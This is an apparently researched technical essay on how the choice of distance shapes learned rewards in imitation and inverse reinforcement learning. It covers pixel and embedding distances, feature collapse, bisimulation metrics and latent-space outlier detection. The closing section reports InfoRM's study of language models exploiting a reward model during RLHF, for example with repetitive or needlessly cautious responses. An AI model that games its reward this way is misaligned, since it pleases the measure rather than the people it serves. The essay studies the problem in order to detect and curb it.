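Even a change of units changes the Lipschitz constant. If the rail's positions are in metres, the reward r̂(s) = 0.5s has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. In decimetres, the same positions are 0, 10 and 20, and the constant is 0.05. The reward at each position and the best policy are the same, but under a rule that L̂ must stay below 0.1, the reward fails in metres and passes in decimetres.

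A bound under one distance carries over to another only if the two are comparable. If d₁(x, y) ≤ C · d₂(x, y) for every pair of inputs, then a reward with slope at most L under d₁ has slope at most C · L under d₂. When the distances differ only in their units, C is the conversion factor, but for some pairs of distances no finite C exists.

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, describe two extremes. The identity metric puts any two different states at distance 1, so every bounded function is Lipschitz under it. On the rail with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, this metric with L = 1 allows any reward from 0 to 1 at every undemonstrated position, whether the position is 2.01 or 500. The trivial metric puts all states at distance 0, so only constant functions are Lipschitz under it, and no constant function fits the three demonstrated rewards.

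### State vectors

Suppose a robot's state vector contains a part's position and tilt. Compared with the robot's new state, demonstration A has the same tilt but is 5 millimetres away, while demonstration B has the same position but differs in tilt by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If position is measured in metres and tilt in radians, A is at distance 0.005 and B at 0.1, so A is nearer. If position is measured in millimetres instead, A is at distance 5 and B is still at 0.1, so B is nearer. A method that starts from the nearest demonstration's reward would use A's reward in the first case and B's in the second.

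The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the data. This removes the units, but it makes the distance depend on how the expert moved. If the standard deviation was 0.01 radians for tilt and 50 millimetres for sideways position, a tilt of 0.1 radians counts as 10 and a sideways miss of 1 millimetre counts as 0.02. This scaling suits a robot carrying coffee but is useless for an insertion task in which a 1-millimetre miss means failure. If a coordinate never varied in the demonstrations, its standard deviation is zero, and the software has to add a small constant before dividing. That arbitrary constant then determines how much any change in the coordinate adds to the distance.

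Joint angles cause a different problem, because −π and π describe the same pose but are 6.28 apart. With L = 0.1, the reward can differ by 0.63 between these two descriptions, and a penalty of 1 per unit of distance can subtract 6.28 from the reward of a pose the expert demonstrated. Replacing the angle with its cosine and sine gives both descriptions the same vector. But if a cable stops the joint from turning past π, the robot has to make a full turn to get from −π to π, so 6.28 is the better distance.

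The designer can also leave coordinates out. In VINS, Luo and colleagues gave the value function and the dynamics model only some of the state coordinates, and report that this apparently improved training and generalisation. States that differ only in an omitted coordinate are then at distance zero, so omitting a coordinate is safe only if it never affects the reward.

### Lighting and movement in pixels

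Euclidean distance between camera images treats each pixel as a separate coordinate. In a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels with values from 0 to 1, making every pixel 0.1 darker changes 7,056 coordinates by 0.1 each, which is a distance of √(7,056 · 0.01) = 8.4.

Suppose the image contains a 4 × 4 pixel square that differs from a plain background by 1. If the square moves far enough that its old and new positions don't overlap, 16 pixels change at the old position and 16 at the new one, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √32, or about 5.66.

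| Change in the image | Distance | Largest change in reward if L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 darker | 8.40 | 0.84 |
| Object moves 1 pixel sideways | 2.83 | 0.28 |
| Object moves 2 pixels sideways | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Object moves 4 pixels sideways | 5.66 | 0.57 |
| Object moves 40 pixels sideways | 5.66 | 0.57 |

The pixel distance between two images stops growing once the object has moved by its own width. An image of a part lying just beside the hole is therefore as far from an image of a successful insertion as an image of a part on the other side of the table. An image of the same successful insertion in a slightly dimmer room is farther away than both.

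Changing L does not solve this. If success should earn 1 and a dropped part 0, L must be at least 1/5.66, or about 0.18. Even that minimum lets the dimming change the reward by up to 1.48, more than the difference between success and failure, and a larger L allows a larger change.

A distance penalty has the same problem. With a weight of λ, it subtracts 8.4λ from the reward for a successful insertion in a dim room but only 5.66λ from the reward for a dropped part in normal light. If the room is dim, the dropped part is at distance √(8.4² + 5.66²) = 10.13 from the demonstrated image, so its penalty is only 1.73λ larger than the penalty for success. Dimming the room therefore removes more than two thirds of the extra penalty for dropping the part. A policy usually cannot control the lights, but it can control the shadow of its own arm, and it may learn to avoid casting one to reduce the penalty.

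Noise-based negatives don't work well on pixels either. Luo and colleagues note that their Gaussian perturbations may not make sense for images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel moves the image by about 4.2, further than moving the object by two pixels does, but it only makes the picture of the demonstrated scene grainy, which no robot action would do. Training on such negatives lowers the score of grainy images and provides no information about dropped parts. Luo and colleagues suggest perturbing a learned representation instead, perhaps one trained without labels.

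### Distances that match human judgement

Blurring a photograph is a large change to the eye but a small one in pixel distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) measured how often pixel distance and human judgment differ. People saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. They agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Pixel distance matched their choices 63.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Distances between the internal features of three image classifiers matched 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, closing about a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement.

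Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a network, scales the features at each location to a standard length, weights them, and adds up the squared differences. The squaring causes a problem if a designer uses LPIPS in a slope bound. Suppose the features move a distance of 1 along a line. The squared distance is 1 for a single step, but the squared distances for a hundred steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.01. A reward that obeyed the bound at every step could therefore change very little along the line, and the total change allowed shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller. Taking the square root of the sum of squared differences avoids this, because the result is an ordinary distance between feature vectors.

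Agreement with people's judgements of similarity is also the wrong test for many tasks. A peg beside its hole looks almost the same as a peg inside it, but only the second is a successful insertion. Zhang and colleagues point out that similarity depends on context, and they give the example of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. A robot that sorts by colour needs a distance that puts the red circle closer to the red square.

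A better classifier does not always give a better distance. Zhang and colleagues found that networks whose features were more useful for classification also tended to match human judgement better. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that this correlation can be negative, and questions whether a perceptual distance needs deep features at all.

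### A reward computed from an embedding

A reward network for images typically computes an embedding φ(x) and then a reward from it, so r̂(x) = g(φ(x)). If g has slope at most L_g, then

|r̂(x) − r̂(x′)| ≤ L_g · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

This limits how much the reward changes per unit of distance in the embedding. What it means for images depends on φ.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee, and engineers trained its encoder only on images of upright cups. Tilt never varied, so the embedding records where the cup is and nothing about its tilt. A demonstrated image of an upright cup has a reward of 1. An image of the same cup tipped over in the same place has the same embedding, with these consequences:

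- The tipped cup gets a reward of 1, however small or large L_g is.
- The upper and lower envelopes both equal 1 there, so even the worst-case reward is 1.
- A distance penalty measured in the embedding is zero.
- If the designer adds images of tipped cups as negatives with a target of 0 and keeps φ fixed, g can't separate them from the upright cups. With equal numbers of each, a least-squares fit gives both 0.5.

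Negative examples can help if training also updates φ, because the encoder can then learn to represent tilt. But the designer has to think of tipped cups to include them.

The opposite failure occurs when the encoder φ maps a small change in the image to a large change in the embedding. If a faint shadow changes the pixels by 0.2 but moves the embedding by 5, then with L_g = 1 the reward can change by as much as 5, a slope of 25 in pixel distance. To rule this out, the designer has to bound the Lipschitz constant of φ as well as that of g.

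Some methods use an embedding distance as the reward itself. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes an earlier method, VIP, which defines the reward by the distance to a goal image in a learned representation. The paper's own method encodes the successful final states of the demonstrations with the policy's existing visual encoder. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) covers related rewards that compare the encoded trajectories of the expert and the learner.

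In its simplest form, this reward is −‖φ(x) − φ(goal)‖. It is smooth, with a slope of at most 1 in the embedding, and no input can score above the goal, which is a kind of relative pessimism. However, a tipped cup with the same embedding as the goal would get the highest possible score.

### Feature collapse and two-sided bounds

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give an example in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in a plane, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a point well away from both clusters landed on top of one of them. The task needed only the direction that separates the clusters, so losing the other direction did not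 increase the training loss.

Deep kernel learning feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Its training objective favours feature collapse, because one term falls as the features of different inputs become more similar.

In one test, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had to flag pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. The score is the chance that a model is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. One model scored 0.498 without protection against collapse and 0.959 with it. A second went from 0.876 to 0.958. The protected versions also used a different network architecture, which may account for part of the gain. The unprotected models still classified familiar photographs with about 94% accuracy, so a test on familiar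 data would not have revealed the problem.

The protection is a two-sided Lipschitz bound, also called a bi-Lipschitz condition. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, write it as

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖, with L₁ above zero.

The right-hand side is the usual slope bound, which limits how much the embedding can stretch distances, and the left-hand side keeps it from collapsing different inputs together. If a tipped cup and an upright one are 4 apart in pixel distance and L₁ is 0.5, their embeddings must be at least 2 apart.

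Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways to impose the condition:

- A two-sided gradient penalty is easy to add but only encourages the bound. It can also miss a collapse, because a function can have slope 1 everywhere and still ignore some directions. For example, f(a, b) = a has slope 1 but does not depend on b.
- Reversible networks can guarantee the bound but use much more memory and can be hard to train.
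- Spectral normalisation with residual connections is the method that both papers choose. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, so it computes x + c(x). If c has slope at most 0.5, the correction can cancel at most half of any difference between two inputs and can increase it by at most half, so each layer has L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 1.5.

These constants multiply across layers, so after ten such layers L₁ is only about 0.001 and L₂ is about 58. The guarantee alone therefore allows nearly complete collapse. The layers between the residual blocks also affect the bounds. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, so they normalise those layers too.

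No encoder can satisfy the lower bound for all images if its embedding has fewer dimensions than the image. The test photographs have 3,072 pixel values each and the features have 640 dimensions, so a continuous encoder must give some different images the same features. The bound can hold at most on a lower-dimensional set of images, such as those that real scenes produce. A policy may reach scenes where nobody has checked the bound.

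A two-sided bound in pixel distance also brings back the lighting problem. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 1.5, the dimmed image lies between 4.2 and 12.6 from the original in the embedding, and the image with the moved object lies between 2.8 and 8.5. The encoder can learn to place the image with the moved object further away than the dimmed one, but it can't learn to ignore the dimming. If L₁ and L₂ are closer together, embedding distances match pixel distances more closely, including their oversensitivity to lighting.

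Liu and colleagues define the condition relative to a distance that reflects meaning, and argue that the two bounds together move a network's features towards such a distance. The upper bound stops imperceptible noise from moving the features far, but neither bound distinguishes large pixel changes that matter to the task from those that don't.

They aim for distance awareness, meaning that a model's uncertainty increases with distance from its training data. On unfamiliar inputs, a classifier's best worst-case prediction is to give every class the same probability. For a discriminator that means D = 0.5, which gives a positive reward under −log(1 − D). An encoder that detects novelty therefore still needs a separate term to lower the reward on unfamiliar inputs.

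### Bisimulation metrics and their circularity

A designer could instead measure distance by consequences. Two states are then close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states. A bisimulation metric makes this exact. In the version that Le Lan and colleagues use, it is the smallest distance d that satisfies

d(x, y) = max over actions a of ( |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ · W_d ).

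W_d is the earth mover's distance, measured with d, between the next states reached from x and those reached from y. If the environment has no randomness, W_d is the distance d between the two next states.

This solves the lighting problem. If dimming the room changes neither the rewards nor what happens next, the distance between the dim and bright images is zero. Now suppose the reward is always 1 per step when the cup is upright and 0 when it is spilled, the cup stays as it is forever, and γ is 0.9. The distance d between the two states satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10.

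A designer who knew this distance could also compute the lower envelope without guessing L*. The formula contains the difference in reward, so |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| can never exceed d(x, y), and the true reward has a slope of at most 1. Le Lan and colleagues prove that the optimal action values also have a slope of at most 1.

But computing the distance requires the reward, which offline IRL is trying to learn. If the designer uses r̂ instead, the slope bound rules out no reward, not even one that rises to 1,000 outside the data, because every reward has a slope of at most 1 under its own bisimulation metric. If r̂ wrongly gives the spilled cup a reward of 1 per step forever, the distance from upright to spilled is zero, so a distance penalty cannot correct the mistake.

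The metric collapses when the reward is uninformative. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) points out that if rewards stay at zero, all states are at distance zero from each other, and an embedding trained to match those distances collapses too. The same happens in any method that scores every step as 1. The formula also needs the transitions from both states, and demonstrations do not show where an unvisited state leads.

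Many practical algorithms compute the distance by averaging over the current policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that comparing average rewards hides how the rewards are distributed. Suppose the policy picks each of two actions half the time. In one state both actions earn 1, while in another they earn 10 and −8. The averages are equal, so if the next states also match, the distance is zero, even though a different policy could earn 9 more or 9 less in the second state than in the first.

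Learning such distances with a network is also difficult. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) notes that training them directly in an embedding violates the conditions under which a unique metric is known to exist. In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) find that fixed distances such as the Euclidean one can be too rigid to match behaviour, while fully flexible ones can reduce the training loss without improving the representation. Their own distance has a restricted form that adapts to each pair of states, and it substantially improved several algorithms on simulated robots controlled from images. Those algorithms had rewards to learn from, so the results do not address the circularity.

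Le Lan and colleagues compared metrics in 100 random environments with 200 states each. They revealed the optimal values at some states and estimated the rest by copying from the nearest revealed state. The original bisimulation metric did poorly because it separates states whenever any sequence of actions can distinguish them. One of the best metrics for predicting action values was the largest difference between two states' optimal action values, which is computed from the same values being predicted.

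### Distance from transitions alone

A distance based only on transitions does not require a reward. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from the example of a state just across a wall from the expert's position. The state is close in Euclidean distance, but the agent may have no way through the wall. They point out that a gradient penalty on the raw state builds in this Euclidean distance, whether or not the designer intended it.

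Their method first collects 10,000 pairs of successive states from random behaviour, with no rewards. It then trains a function that predicts how often an agent starting in one state will visit another while heading for a given goal. Part of this function is a state embedding φ, which tends to place states close together if they lead to similar places. Finally, the method freezes φ and trains a critic on the embedded states, applying the gradient penalty in the embedding.

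They tested the method on four simulated robots with one expert trajectory each, with 100 as roughly expert level.

| Robot | Raw states | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 108.3 | 108.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| Walker2D | 62.4 | 106.5 |
| Ant | 40.7 | 90.5 |
| Average | 74.4 | 99.1 |

The difference was larger in mazes, particularly when noise moved the starting point away from the expert's. In a medium-sized maze, moderate noise lowered the score from 118 to −17 with raw states, but only from 145 to 143 with the embedding. This is good evidence that the choice of distance matters in states the expert never visited.

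But a learned embedding does not always help. Another embedding in the same comparison cut the HalfCheetah score from 86 to 46. When Yang and colleagues added their own embedding to a different imitation method, its average fell from 90 on raw states to 53.

As in GAIL, the critic in these experiments kept learning from the agents' new behaviour. The robots' states were vectors, not images. Published comparisons of pixel and embedding distances in learned rewards are hard to find, especially with a frozen reward. A direct test could train one reward with each distance, freeze both, and check which reward scores dropped parts lower than dimmed rooms.

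Random behaviour also has to reach the states that matter. If no random movement tips the cup, the transitions contain no information about spilling, and the embedding may ignore tilt, as the encoder trained on upright cups did.

### Outliers in a language model's latent space

Distance is even harder to define for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance between responses using the reward model's internal representations. Their method, InfoRM, learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It compresses each response into a latent vector, and a training term penalizes information in the vector that does not help predict the choice.

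They collect the latent vectors z of responses that the language model gave before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a new response from these is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

A response has a large Mahalanobis distance if it deviates even slightly in a direction where ordinary responses hardly vary. Suppose two latent coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A response that is off by 10 in the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while one that is off by 1 in the second has a distance of 10. Their Euclidean distances are 10 and 1, which is the opposite order.

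The choice of distance made a large difference. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses that exploited the reward, for example by being repetitive or needlessly cautious. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. In a comparison on one model and dataset, the Euclidean distances of exploiting and normal responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, did not separate them either. The embedding also mattered, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably indicate exploitation.

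Training then subtracts a multiple of D from the reward, which penalizes distance in the latent space. With the Llama 2 model and prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the responses trained with the penalty 39.2% of the time and those trained without it 16.3% of the time; the rest were ties. On prompts that test helpfulness, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. GPT-4 judged both exploitation and quality, so anything it consistently misses affects both results.

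The penalty measures distance from the language model's earlier responses, not from the comparisons used to train the reward model. It therefore keeps the language model near its starting point, where the reward model may or may not be accurate.

The compression that makes exploitation stand out could also hide some failures. If people's choices never depended on whether a citation was real, training would tend to keep that information out of the latent vector. A response with invented citations could then have the same latent vector as one with real citations, and would get the same reward and the same penalty.
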